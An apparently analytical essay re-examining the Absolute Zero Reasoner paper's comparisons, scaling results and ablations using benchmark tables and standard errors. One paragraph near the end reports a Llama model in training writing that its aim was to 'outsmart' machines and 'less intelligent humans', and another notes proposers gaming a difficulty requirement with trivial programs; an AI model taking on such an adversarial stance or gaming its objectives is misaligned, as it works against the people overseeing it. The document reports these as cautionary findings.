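AZR-Coder scores 1.8 points higher overall than Open-Reasoner-Zero, but AZR-Coder started from Qwen2.5's Coder version and Open-Reasoner-Zero from its Base version. The gap could therefore come from either the training problems or the starting models. A fair comparison of training problems needs models that started from the same version, and the AZR paper has enough results to make one for both Base and Coder. Among the models trained from Base, AZR comes second to Open-Reasoner-Zero. Among those trained from Coder, AZR wins easily, but against only two other models, both trained briefly and only on code.

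The headline comparison isn't quite fair, even though the two starting models have almost the same overall average, 39.8 for Base and 40.2 for Coder. Coder starts 3.6 points behind in maths and 4.6 ahead in coding, where training raises scores much less. The four models in the table below that came from Base each gained at least 9.5 points in maths and at most 4.3 in coding.

Changing only the starting model made a 3.6-point difference to AZR's overall score, twice its headline lead. AZR-Coder finished 6.4 points ahead of AZR-Base in coding and 0.7 ahead in maths.

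The table groups the models by starting model and gives their gains in points. It includes Instruct, because Alibaba made it from Base.

| Starting model | Trained model | Coding gain | Maths gain | Overall gain | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (39.8) | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 3.6 | 14.1 | 8.8 | 48.6 |
| Base (39.8) | AZR-Base | 3.2 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 46.8 |
| Base (39.8) | Instruct | 4.3 | 9.5 | 6.9 | 46.7 |
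| Base (39.8) | SimpleRL-Zoo | 2.0 | 11.0 | 6.5 | 46.3 |
| Coder (40.2) | AZR-Coder | 5.0 | 15.2 | 10.2 | 50.4 |
| Coder (40.2) | AceCoder-Rule | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 44.3 |
| Coder (40.2) | AceCoder-RM | 0.7 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 42.4 |

### Starting from Base

Open-Reasoner-Zero scores 1.8 points higher than AZR-Base and 1.8 points lower than AZR-Coder. Neither difference is statistically significant, so AZR-Coder's lead is no stronger evidence for AZR than AZR-Base's deficit is against it.

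The evidence that Open-Reasoner-Zero leads is stronger on the larger mathematics sets. It solved 37 more questions than AZR-Base on MATH500 and 44 more on OlympiadBench, gaps of about 2.8 and 2.4 standard errors. The two models are nearly level in coding. Open-Reasoner-Zero solved 15 more tasks on HumanEval+, while AZR-Base solved 18 more on MBPP+ and about 29 more on LiveCodeBench.

The AZR paper seems to have measured Open-Reasoner-Zero fairly. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 17.9% on AIME 2024, 15.6% on AIME 2025 and 81.4% on MATH500, averaged over 16 answers per question. The AZR paper reports 13.3%, 16.7% and 81.8% for the same model. Using the developers' own figures would raise Open-Reasoner-Zero's maths average by only about half a point.

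Open-Reasoner-Zero was also trained on problems much like the test questions. Hu and colleagues collected AIME exams up to 2023, MATH problems, and olympiad and forum questions, and used programs to generate additional reasoning tasks. AZR-Base was trained without this dataset and still scored within 1.8 points of Open-Reasoner-Zero.

AZR-Base and SimpleRL-Zoo are effectively tied. AZR-Base averages 38.4 in maths and SimpleRL-Zoo averages 38.5, although SimpleRL-Zoo trained on mathematics and AZR-Base on programs. AZR-Base is 1.2 points ahead in coding, which is less than one standard error.

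Measured gains are less reliable than these decimals suggest. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025; a different Zeng from the AceCoder paper's) reports an average gain of 17.2 points from the same training recipe on five of the six mathematics benchmarks, while the AZR paper reports 13.2 on those five. Part of the difference probably arises because *SimpleRL-Zoo* used greedy decoding for the starting model but random sampling for the trained one. This 4-point difference in one model's measured gain is larger than the 2.2 points separating the SimpleRL-Zoo model from AZR-Base on the same five benchmarks.

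The tie with Instruct is perhaps AZR's best result here. According to Zhao and colleagues, Alibaba turned Base into Instruct with about 1 million supervised examples and 150,000 reinforcement-learning pairs. AZR-Base reached the same overall average without any of that data. However, Alibaba was building a general assistant, so much of the data presumably had little to do with coding contests or mathematics exams.

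How AZR compares with models trained on curated data depends heavily on which data those models were trained on. Hu and colleagues trained on sets ranging from the 7,500 MATH training problems to their own 57,000, and MATH500 scores rose with the size of the set. Training on MATH alone soon stopped helping. Difficulty also matters. Zeng, Huang and colleagues trained Base on each of three sets of roughly 8,000 problems, and it did worst with the easiest set. AZR matches a model trained on a small, standard collection and trails one trained on a larger, more varied collection. With a Llama starting model, SimpleRL-Zoo was slightly ahead of AZR.

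### Starting from Coder

AZR-Coder leads AceCoder-Rule by 6.1 points overall and AceCoder-RM by 8.0. Both gaps are more than three standard errors, so they are very unlikely to be due to chance.

Most of AZR-Coder's lead over AceCoder-Rule is in maths. Its coding average is 1.6 points higher, which is less than one standard error, but its maths average is 10.6 points higher. It solved 49 more questions on MATH500 and 73 more on OlympiadBench, so the maths lead doesn't depend on a few AIME questions.

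This is good evidence that the programs AZR generated for itself improved mathematical performance more than AceCoder's programming exercises did, but weaker evidence about coding, which the AceCoder models were trained for. The AceCoder models were trained on AI-written problems, so the comparison doesn't really test AZR against human-written data.

AceCoder's improvement is hard to determine because the AceCoder and AZR teams got very different scores for Coder before training. AceCoder-Rule gained 25 points on HumanEval+ in tests by Zeng and colleagues, the AceCoder team, but nothing in the AZR paper. Its final scores roughly agree, at 78.0% and 80.5%. Final scores are therefore a better basis than gains for comparing two models that share a starting point.

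### Do AZR's gains carry over to mathematics better?

Zhao and colleagues contrast the code-trained models' average maths gain of 0.65 points with AZR-Base's 10.9 and AZR-Coder's 15.2, and conclude that AZR generalises much better from one subject to the other. The average is about right, but it combines two very different groups:

| Model | Starting model | Maths average before | Maths average after | Change |
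|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceCoder-RM | Instruct | 37.0 | 37.4 | +0.4 |
| AceCoder-Rule | Instruct | 37.0 | 36.9 | −0.1 |
| CodeR1-LC2k | Instruct | 37.0 | 35.6 | −1.4 |
| CodeR1-12k | Instruct | 37.0 | 33.5 | −3.5 |
| AceCoder-RM | Coder | 23.9 | 27.5 | +3.6 |
| AceCoder-Rule | Coder | 23.9 | 28.5 | +4.6 |

The six models gained an average of 0.6 points. The four that started from Instruct lost about 1.2 points on average, and the two that started from Coder gained an average of 4.1.

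Instruct had much less room to improve because Alibaba's tuning had already raised its maths average 9.5 points above Base, almost as much as AZR training added to Base. AZR-Base and AZR-Coder finished with maths averages of 38.4 and 39.1, only slightly above where these four models began. The four also fall outside the zero setting in the strict sense, since Instruct had already learned from worked solutions. The paper's appendix lists the CodeR1 models' starting point as a long-context version of Instruct. The results table doesn't include that version's scores, so the CodeR1 models' true changes could be somewhat different.

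AZR-Coder gained 15.2 points, while the code-trained models that started from the same base gained 3.6 and 4.6. AZR's gain is more than three times as large as either, so a narrower version of the claim still holds. AZR-Base's 10.9-point gain has no equivalent comparison because none of the code-trained models started from Base.

AZR has no clear advantage over maths-trained models in coding gains. Open-Reasoner-Zero improved on Base by 3.6 points in coding, slightly more than AZR-Base's 3.2, even though AZR-Base trained only on programs. Zhao and colleagues give a lower average of 2.0 points for maths-trained models because they also include SimpleRL-Zoo, which gained 2.0, and Oat-Zero, which gained 0.5.

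### How much training did each model get?

Even when two models start from the same base, a longer or larger training run could explain a higher score. Step counts are a poor measure of training size, because the number of responses per step varies widely.

AZR trains for 500 steps and updates the model on 384 responses at each step, half of them proposals and half solutions, for a total of 192,000. It also makes up to 1,536 extra attempts per step to measure how hard the new problems are, so the full run generates up to 960,000 responses.

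AceCoder trained for fewer steps than AZR, and each 80-step run from Coder took 48 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips. Zeng and colleagues made one pass through about 22,000 questions and sampled eight programs for each, or roughly 176,000 in total. AZR generated about five times as many responses but updated the model on only slightly more than AceCoder did. Zeng and colleagues expected much larger gains from longer training, so AZR-Coder's lead over their models might shrink if both were trained with the same amount of computing.

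Open-Reasoner-Zero trained on about 21 times as many responses per step as AZR. Hu and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each of 128 problems, or 8,192 per step, which would come to 4.1 million over 500 steps. Some of Open-Reasoner-Zero's advantage over AZR-Base may come from this extra training rather than from better problems.

The training recipes differ in other ways. AZR penalises badly formatted responses. Zeng, Huang and colleagues tried a similar penalty on Base and found that accuracy suffered later in training, so they rewarded only correct answers. Comparing AZR-Base with SimpleRL-Zoo therefore tests the whole recipes, not just the source of the problems.

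### The missing comparison

The most useful missing experiment would train Coder on curated mathematics, or on a mixture of mathematics and code. Without it, nobody can tell how much of AZR-Coder's first place comes from training on self-set problems and how much from starting with Coder. The existing projects don't provide this comparison, because Open-Reasoner-Zero started from Base and the ten starting models in *SimpleRL-Zoo* include a Math version of Qwen2.5 but no Coder version.

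PRIME-Zero trained on both subjects, but it started from the Math version, not from Coder as the AZR paper's main results table lists. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* also names the Math version as the starting point for its experiments. PRIME-Zero is therefore not the missing experiment, which would have to start from Coder.

Measured from its real starting model, PRIME-Zero gained 16.3 points in maths and lost 7.8 in coding, which is a large loss. Using Coder as the baseline would overstate both changes, giving a gain of 21.9 points and a loss of 19.4.

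Training on mathematics and code together doesn't have to damage coding. The PRIME team's main model first learned from worked solutions, then trained on both subjects for 592 steps. In that second stage, its score rose from 66.2% to 79.2% on MATH500 and from 17.8% to 28.6% on an earlier version of LiveCodeBench. It also began as a Math model, so we can't tell from its results how Coder would have responded to the same training.

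The experiment matters because two rough estimates of its result put different models ahead. If Open-Reasoner-Zero's training added the same 8.8 points to Coder as it did to Base, the model would score 49.0, which is 1.4 points below AZR-Coder. If switching to Coder raised Open-Reasoner-Zero's score by 3.6 points, as it did AZR's, the model would score 52.2, which is 1.8 points above AZR-Coder.

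## How do the gains depend on the starting model's size and family?

Zhao and colleagues trained AZR from six starting models: the two 7B models, the 3B and 14B Coder versions of Qwen2.5, the 14B Base version, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. All six improved overall. Among the Coder models, the larger ones gained more, but only in mathematics. Size made much less difference to the Base models' gains. Llama gained the least of the six, and training on a small set of curated mathematics problems improved it slightly more than AZR did.

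The table shows each model's averages before and after AZR training. The paper gives no averages for the 14B Base model, so those in the table are calculated from its nine separate scores. Because of rounding, a gain can differ by 0.1 from the difference between the two averages shown.

| Starting model | Coding average | Coding gain | Maths average | Maths gain | Overall average | Overall gain |
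|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B Coder | 51.2 → 54.9 | 3.7 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 7.7 | 35.0 → 40.7 | 5.7 |
| 7B Coder | 56.6 → 61.6 | 5.0 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 15.2 | 40.2 → 50.4 | 10.2 |
| 14B Coder | 60.0 → 63.6 | 3.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 22.8 | 40.1 → 53.3 | 13.2 |
| 7B Base | 52.0 → 55.2 | 3.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 10.9 | 39.8 → 46.8 | 7.0 |
| 14B Base | 55.5 → 58.2 | 2.8 | 28.7 → 41.9 | 13.3 | 42.1 → 50.1 | 8.0 |
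| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.1 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 3.4 | 16.0 → 19.2 | 3.2 |

### Where did the larger Coder models gain more?

Zhao and colleagues emphasise the overall gains of the three Coder models, which rose with model size from 5.7 points at 3B to 10.2 at 7B and 13.2 at 14B. They summarise this as "Bigger bases yield bigger gains" and suggest that AZR would benefit from still larger models.

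The coding gains don't follow this pattern. They were 3.7 points at 3B, 5.0 at 7B and 3.6 at 14B, while the maths gains rose from 7.7 points at 3B to 15.2 at 7B and 22.8 at 14B. The next table breaks the gains down by benchmark. The paper lists the 7B model's MATH500 gain as 22.6 points, but the score rose from 54.0 to 72.6, a gain of 18.6.

| Benchmark | 3B Coder | 7B Coder | 14B Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
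| HumanEval+ | +4.2 | +3.0 | +3.7 |
| MBPP+ | +3.1 | +0.3 | −0.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | +4.4 | +11.8 | +7.6 |
| MATH500 | +11.0 | +18.6 | +23.8 |
| Minerva | +7.7 | +19.1 | +21.3 |
| OlympiadBench | +10.4 | +16.3 | +20.8 |
| AMC 2023 | +17.5 | +17.5 | +27.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.0 | +13.3 | +23.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | +6.7 | +20.0 |

The two larger models, 7B and 14B, had less room to improve on the easier coding benchmarks. They already solved more than three quarters of HumanEval+ and about 70% of MBPP+ before AZR training. Most of their coding gains came from LiveCodeBench, where the 7B model started at 19.9% and the 14B model at 31.4%.

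In mathematics, the 7B model gained more than the 3B model on every benchmark except AMC, where their gains were equal. The 14B model gained more overall than the 7B model, largely because of the small AIME and AMC contest sets. Training added 24 correct answers on these sets for the 14B model and 13 for the 7B model. The 11 extra correct answers account for about three quarters of the difference between the two models' maths gains.

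Results are steadier on the three larger sets, MATH500, Minerva and OlympiadBench, where the average gain was 9.7 points at 3B, 18.0 at 7B and 22.0 at 14B. The gain still grows with size, but about two thirds of the increase comes between 3B and 7B.

### The 14B Coder model's low starting score

The 14B Coder model gained 7.6 points more in maths than the 7B Coder model, but about half of that difference comes from its lower starting score. It started at 20.2, 3.7 points below the 7B model, and finished at 43.0, 3.9 points above it.

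That starting score is surprisingly low. The 14B Coder model solved none of the 60 AIME questions. On Minerva it scored 10.7%, below the 3B Coder model's 18.4% and the 14B Base model's 28.3%. It would be strange if the 14B Coder model really had less mathematical ability than a model from the same series with less than a quarter of its parameters.

A more likely explanation is that some of the starting model's answers failed for reasons largely unrelated to mathematics. A pretrained model may put its answer where the grading program doesn't find it, or keep writing after giving its answer. AZR's format penalty could correct such problems quickly, and part of the 22.8-point gain would then come from better-presented answers. The paper doesn't report how often each model's answers failed this way, so we can't tell how large that part is.

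Differences in test set-up, which probably explain the 7B Coder model's widely varying starting score on HumanEval+, don't affect every size equally. In *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024), scores on HumanEval+ rise steadily with size:

| Coder starting model | HumanEval+ in Alibaba's tests | HumanEval+ in the AZR paper |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 42.7 | 67.1 |
| 7B | 53.0 | 80.5 |
| 14B | 57.9 | 76.8 |

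The AZR paper's scores are higher by 24.4, 27.5 and 18.9 points, and the 14B model scores below the 7B model. These are coding scores, so they don't prove that anything went wrong in the mathematics tests, but they show that a change of set-up can reverse how the model sizes rank.

Final scores are probably more reliable, because by then every model has practised answering in the required format for hundreds of steps. The Coder models' final maths averages are 26.5 at 3B, 39.1 at 7B and 43.0 at 14B, a gain of 12.6 points from 3B to 7B but only 3.9 from 7B to 14B.

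### The 3B model stopped improving early

During training, Zhao and colleagues also tracked the models' scores on the three in-distribution tests, which ask for the input or output of a short program. The 7B and 14B models kept improving after 200 steps, while the 3B model appeared to level off.

The 3B model seems to have stopped improving much even on these tests, which cover the tasks it was practising, so poor transfer isn't the obvious explanation for why it didn't keep improving on mathematics benchmarks.

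One possible reason is that a small model runs out of useful problems, because it has to write programs hard enough to learn from and then solve some of them itself. Another is that the training settings didn't suit it. Zhao and colleagues used the same learning rate, batch size and other settings for every model, and don't report trying different ones for the 3B model. Training the 3B model with adjusted settings would help separate these explanations.

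### Size mattered less for the Base models

The two Base models also show the effect of size, though Zhao and colleagues leave them out of their scaling comparison. The 14B Base model's overall score rose 8.0 points, from 42.1 to 50.1, while the 7B Base model's rose 7.0. Doubling the size therefore added 1 point to the overall gain, compared with 3 points for the Coder models. For both Base and Coder models, the extra gain was all in maths.

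The 14B Base model finished just below the 7B Coder model, which reached 50.4. Switching from the 7B Base model to the 7B Coder model therefore improved AZR's final score about as much as doubling the Base model's size.

After training, the 14B Base model's score fell from 78.0% to 70.7% on HumanEval+, a loss of 12 tasks, but rose from 21.7% to 35.2% on LiveCodeBench, a gain of about 119 problems. The HumanEval+ drop is about two standard errors if the model's results before and after training have a correlation of 0.5, so it may be a real decline. The 7B Base model's HumanEval+ score also fell, by three tasks, while all three Coder models improved, and the reason isn't clear.

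Zhao and colleagues compared their 3B and 14B models only with the corresponding starting models, because they knew of no established baselines at those sizes. That was a fair reason for the Coder models, but *SimpleRL-Zoo*, which the AZR paper cites, provided a suitable comparison for the 14B Base model. Zeng, Huang and colleagues had trained the same starting model on roughly 8,000 curated mathematics problems and tested it on all of AZR's six mathematics benchmarks except AIME 2025.

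The two teams measured almost identical starting averages on those five benchmarks, 33.5 in *SimpleRL-Zoo* and 33.7 in the AZR paper. After training, the curated-data model averaged 49.3 and the AZR model 46.3. The curated-data model was 4.0 points ahead on MATH500 and 2.4 on OlympiadBench. The two models tied on Minerva, and AZR was 5 points (two questions) ahead on AMC.

Much of the remaining difference comes from AIME 2024, where the curated-data model scored 23.3% with one answer per question but only 14.2% when Zeng, Huang and colleagues averaged its score over 32 answers. Using the second figure reduces its lead from 3.0 points to 1.2. The two teams also sampled answers differently. The 14B result looks much like the 7B one, with AZR close to a model trained on a small curated set but not ahead of it in maths.

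*SimpleRL-Zoo* also covers a much wider range of sizes. The table gives its Base models' averages on the same five benchmarks.

| Qwen2.5 Base model | Before training | After training on curated maths | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.0 |
| 1.5B | 11.0 | 28.4 | 17.3 |
| 7B | 30.7 | 47.9 | 17.2 |
| 14B | 33.5 | 49.3 | 15.8 |
| 32B | 36.5 | 55.1 | 18.6 |

With training on curated data, final scores rose with each increase in model size, but gains did not rise consistently. The smallest model gained the least, and there was no clear trend from 1.5B to 32B.

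Model size could still affect AZR differently from training on curated data. A fixed set of 8,000 problems is easier for larger models, so a strong model may soon have little left to learn from it. AZR's proposer can keep generating harder problems, which should help larger models most. On the same five benchmarks, AZR's gain rose from 11.0 points for the 7B Base model to 12.6 for the 14B, while the gain from curated data fell from 17.2 to 15.8. These changes are consistent with this explanation but too small to confirm it.

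### Does extra code pretraining help with maths?

The 7B Coder model started 3.6 points below the 7B Base model in maths and finished 0.7 points above it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models with stronger initial coding skills gain more general reasoning ability from AZR. This is plausible, because all of AZR's practice consists of Python programs. A model that programs well should write more varied problems and make fewer mistakes when tracing them, and so learn more from each step.

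The same pattern is stronger at 14B, where the Coder version started 8.4 points below Base in maths and finished 1.1 above it. But these final leads are very small. The 0.7-point gap at 7B has a standard error of about 3 points if the two models' errors are independent, or about 2 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

They also depend on a few contest questions. At 7B, the Coder model solved three more AIME and AMC questions than the Base model, and at 14B it solved five more. On the three larger mathematics sets, which have 1,447 questions between them, the Base models finished ahead at both sizes:

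| Size | Correct answers after AZR, Base | Correct answers after AZR, Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 736 | 720 |
| 14B | 778 | 745 |

These differences aren't statistically significant either. The Base and Coder models most likely finish at about the same level in maths, which leaves the question of how the Coder models caught up.

Besides the catalyst theory, another possible explanation is that the Coder models had more mathematical ability than their starting scores showed. Alibaba trained them on mathematics data as well as code, according to *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report*. If the models already knew the mathematics but presented their answers badly, almost any reinforcement learning with a clear answer format would have raised their maths scores. The AceCoder results offer some support, since training on ordinary programming exercises also raised the 7B Coder model's maths average, though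 by less than a third as much as AZR did.

Training the Coder model on curated mathematics would help decide between these explanations. If the Coder model caught up with a Base model trained on the same problems, catching up wouldn't depend on AZR's coding practice. Running AZR on the Math version of Qwen2.5 would help too. The catalyst theory predicts that this version, which had the lowest coding average of the four 7B variants, would gain relatively little.

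The Coder models' advantage in coding is much clearer. They started about 4.5 points ahead of the Base models at both sizes and finished 6.4 points ahead at 7B and 5.3 points ahead at 14B. This advantage accounts for most of the difference between the Base and Coder models' final overall averages.

### Llama gained less, with AZR and with curated data

Zhao and colleagues trained only one model outside the Qwen2.5 family, Llama-3.1-8B. They compared it with a Llama model from *SimpleRL-Zoo*, which they say was trained on 8,500 curated mathematics problems. AZR raised Llama's overall average by 3.2 points, from 16.0 to 19.2, while training on the curated problems raised it by 4.5, to 20.5.

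| Benchmark | Llama before training | After AZR | After curated maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 31.7 | 35.4 | 38.4 |
| MBPP+ | 53.7 | 50.8 | 55.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.0 | 8.5 | 7.4 |
| MATH500 | 10.6 | 13.2 | 22.2 |
| Minerva | 5.5 | 14.0 | 8.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 2.1 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Coding average | 28.5 | 31.6 | 33.7 |
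| Maths average | 3.4 | 6.8 | 7.2 |

The final overall gap of 1.3 points is about one standard error, so the two methods are effectively tied. However, the curated-data model solved 45 more questions on MATH500, a gap of almost four standard errors. This isn't surprising, since that model had trained on similar problems. AZR solved 14 more questions on Minerva, although that gap is slightly less than two standard errors.

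The coding results are harder to explain. The Llama model trained on mathematics gained 5.2 points in coding, while the one trained on Python with AZR gained 3.1. After AZR training, Llama also solved 11 fewer MBPP+ tasks than before. With Qwen2.5-7B Base, AZR produced the larger coding gain.

Llama's starting score on LiveCodeBench also looks suspicious. Before AZR training, the model solved none of the 880 problems, although it solved 203 of the 378 tasks in MBPP+. LiveCodeBench is much harder, but a score of exactly zero suggests that the testing program often couldn't find usable code in the model's replies. The rise from 0 to 8.5% accounts for 1.4 points of Llama's overall gain of 3.2. That overall gain is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance, but without LiveCodeBench it would be only about 1.5 standard errors.

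Most of these benchmarks are also too hard for Llama to show much progress. Even after AZR training, it solved only 3 of the 100 AIME and AMC questions. Zeng, Huang and colleagues also tested their Llama model on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, and its score rose from 39.7% to 79.2% with training. Their training data included other GSM8K problems, which favoured their model, but the result still shows that a weak model can make large gains that olympiad questions don't measure. The AZR paper doesn't include a mathematics test at this level.

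### Why did Llama gain so little?

Zhao and colleagues attribute Llama's small gain to its weaker starting ability, which they say fits their finding that stronger models gain more. Among the Qwen models, however, starting scores predict gains poorly. The two 7B and two 14B models all started with overall scores between 39.8 and 42.1, but their gains ranged from 7.0 to 13.2 points. The 14B Base model had the highest starting score and the second-smallest gain of the four. Size can't explain Llama's result either, since it has more parameters than the 7B Qwen models.

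The training recipe may have limited Llama's gains. Zeng, Huang and colleagues found that complex prompts often made training unstable for models that follow instructions poorly, so they gave Llama a simpler prompt. They also tried a format penalty, which worked less well for Llama than for Qwen2.5-7B Base. Llama's responses quickly grew longer without becoming more accurate, and training eventually collapsed.

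AZR also used a format penalty, and Zhao and colleagues gave Llama the same prompt layout as the Qwen models. Llama's scores improved, so its AZR training evidently didn't collapse, but less strict format rules might have worked better. Removing the rules entirely would make AZR harder to run, because Python has to extract the proposer's program before it can check it.

Llama responds weakly to curated data as well. On the five mathematics benchmarks that the two papers share, it gained 5.8 points in *SimpleRL-Zoo*'s tests. Only one of the ten models in that project gained less, an early 7B model from Mistral. A newer 24B Mistral model started at only 17.3 but gained 23.8 points, more than any Qwen model in the project. A low starting score therefore doesn't always lead to a small gain, and models outside the Qwen family can improve a lot. Researchers still disagree about why Qwen models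 respond so readily to this kind of training.

At step 132 of Llama's training, while designing a program that would be hard to trace, the model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and recommend more research on safety in self-improving systems. The proposer's prompt had asked for a difficult I.Q. test, which may explain part of the remark, but not its reference to less intelligent humans.

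### How much can six models show about scaling?

The paper reports one result for each starting model and gives no range across repeated runs, so each result apparently comes from a single training run. These results therefore don't show how much the final scores would vary between runs. Repeated runs would be especially useful for AZR because two AZR runs would soon have different practice problems, while runs that use a fixed set of problems share their training data.

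Sampling error adds to this uncertainty, and comparing two gains involves the errors of four scores. The table compares each difference in overall gain with its standard error, assuming the four scores' errors are independent.

| Comparison | Difference in overall gain (points) | Standard error (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B and 14B Coder | 7.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 3B and 7B Coder | 4.5 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
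| 7B and 14B Coder | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 7B and 14B Base | 1.0 | 2.4 | 0.4 |

There is fairly strong evidence that the 3B model gained less than the 14B model, but only weak evidence that 14B models gain more than 7B models. Even if all the scores had a correlation of 0.5, the ratio for the 7B and 14B Coder models would rise only to about 1.8, below the usual threshold of two. The order of the three Coder gains isn't strong evidence either, because three random numbers will be in increasing order one time in six.

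The comparison also doesn't show whether a larger model would do better than a smaller one trained for longer with the same amount of compute. Each model presumably trained for about the same number of steps, but a step takes much more compute with 14 billion parameters than with 3 billion. The 3B model's early plateau suggests that extra steps wouldn't have helped it much, but the 7B model was still improving after 200 steps.

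The results provide even less evidence about the effect of model family. Llama differs from the Qwen models in its pretraining data, its starting scores and how well it follows instructions, so a single Llama run can't show which of these differences matters. Other teams have since tested AZR on Qwen3 and on OctoThinker, a group of Llama models with extra mathematics training.

Zhao and colleagues leave the search for a scaling law to future work. They could have tested a wider range of sizes within the Coder series alone, which Alibaba had also released with 0.5, 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. The six sizes cover a 64-fold range, whereas the largest model in the AZR paper is less than five times the size of the smallest.

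## How much do the self-set problems contribute to the scores?

AZR-Base gained 7.0 points overall from training. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the training without rewarding the model for the problems it set, it still gained 5.6 points. Learning to set better problems therefore seems to add little. The problems themselves may matter a great deal, because the model still wrote its own in that run. Measuring their contribution would require training the same model on human-written programs instead, and no published study appears to have done that with AZR.

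### Removing one part at a time

In an ablation, researchers remove one part of a method, train again and compare the scores. Zhao and colleagues ran four ablations, all on the 7B Base model because they had limited computing resources.

| Version | Coding average | Maths average | Overall average | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AZR | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 | 7.0 |
| No training as proposer | 54.8 | 36.0 | 45.4 | 5.6 |
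| No past examples shown to the proposer | 54.4 | 33.1 | 43.8 | 4.0 |
| No induction problems | 54.2 | 33.3 | 43.8 | 4.0 |
| Deduction problems only | 54.6 | 32.0 | 43.3 | 3.5 |
| Starting model | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 | – |

Training on deduction alone, where the model predicts a program's output, produced half of the full gain. Adding abduction raised the overall average by only 0.5 points. Adding induction, where the model writes a program, raised it by another 3.0 points.

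Although induction is the problem type most like a coding benchmark, removing it lowered the maths average by 5.1 points and the coding average by only 1.0. Maths averages also fell much more than coding averages in the other ablations, by 2.4 to 6.4 points compared with 0.4 to 0.8.

In the version without past examples, the proposer's prompt for deduction and abduction problems was the same every time, and the overall average fell by 3.0 points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the examples make the problems more varied.

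The standard error of a gap between two overall averages is 1.25 to 1.8 points. The 3.5-point loss with deduction alone is 1.9 to 2.8 standard errors, so it is probably real. The two 3.0-point losses are slightly weaker evidence, at 1.7 to 2.4 standard errors. The 1.4-point loss without proposer training is only about one standard error, and getting five fewer AIME questions right would be enough to produce it. Each version also seems to have been trained only once.

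### Training the proposer adds little

In the version without proposer training, the model received no reward for setting good problems, but it still wrote new ones at every step. Its problem-setting could also still change as it learned to solve, because both roles share the same parameters. The 1.4 points therefore estimate the value of the proposer's reward, not the value of self-set problems.

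Zhao and colleagues conclude that training the proposer helps but may not be the most critical factor for now. They suggest that the proposer and solver roles may interfere with each other. When one model learns two tasks, an update that improves it at one can make it worse at the other. If learning to set problems makes the model a slightly worse solver, this would cancel part of the benefit of better problems. Training a separate model for each role would test this explanation.

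A later paper, *CompassPlay* (2026), includes the same comparison for the 7B Coder model, trained for 200 steps. Its coding tests are LiveCodeBench and the two CRUXEval tests, which resemble AZR's practice problems. Its five mathematics tests include school arithmetic but not AIME. The averages below are therefore not comparable with those in the AZR paper.

| Version | Coding tests | Mathematics tests |
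|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| AZR without proposer training | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Full AZR | 56.9 | 47.7 |

Proposer training added 1.9 points in coding and nothing in mathematics, whereas in the original ablation most of the benefit was in mathematics. The full AZR scores are averages over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points in coding and 1.1 in mathematics. The version without proposer training had only one run, so the coding difference may be partly due to chance. Even so, in both experiments about 80% or more of the gain remained without proposer training.

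Proposer training also takes a lot of time. In *CompassPlay*, the trial attempts that determine the proposer's reward took 44% of the time for each AZR step. The run without proposer training still included these attempts, although it didn't use the reward. Without them, it could have completed roughly 1.8 times as many steps in the same time. A comparison at equal training time might therefore favour leaving the proposer untrained.

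Training the proposer helped more in two other self-play methods. In *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025), freezing the proposer lowered scores across models and benchmarks. In *Search Self-play* (2025), which trains models to answer questions by searching, a solver trained with a fixed proposer soon earned about 90% of the possible reward and had little left to learn. Training both the proposer and the solver produced the highest scores.

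These results don't necessarily conflict with AZR's. A frozen proposer keeps setting the same kinds of problems as the solver improves, but AZR's untrained proposer uses the solver's current parameters, so it may improve with the solver even without its own reward.

### Would a different reward work better?

AZR's reward favours problems the solver rarely gets right. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) tried favouring problems the solver gets right half the time. Their proposer received a reward of 1 − 2|s − 0.5| instead of 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate.

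| Correct attempts out of 8 | AZR's reward | Reward aimed at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

Earlier research had suggested that a model learns most from problems it solves about half the time. Many training algorithms compare several answers to the same problem, and those answers differ most when half are right. But a new reward favoring such problems lowered AZR's final validation accuracy by 2%.

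One possible reason is that AZR's algorithm compares answers to different problems instead, so the argument for 50% is weaker here. The difference could also be noise, since Chae and colleagues report no repeated runs. Either way, the result doesn't justify replacing AZR's reward with theirs.

Zhao and colleagues also tried rewarding the proposer for variety, either for programs that differed from the examples in its prompt or for unusual inputs and outputs. Neither reward made a significant difference. They also tried to make problems harder by requiring new programs to use earlier ones as components, but the model often wrote a program that only returned the earlier program's result, which made the problem no harder.

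The reward in *CompassPlay* did better. It uses 32 problems with worked solutions from the MATH dataset as a reference, though the solver never trains on them. For each problem the proposer writes, it calculates how training on the solution would change the model's parameters and compares that with the change that would help most on the reference problems. The more closely the directions of the two changes match, the higher the reward.

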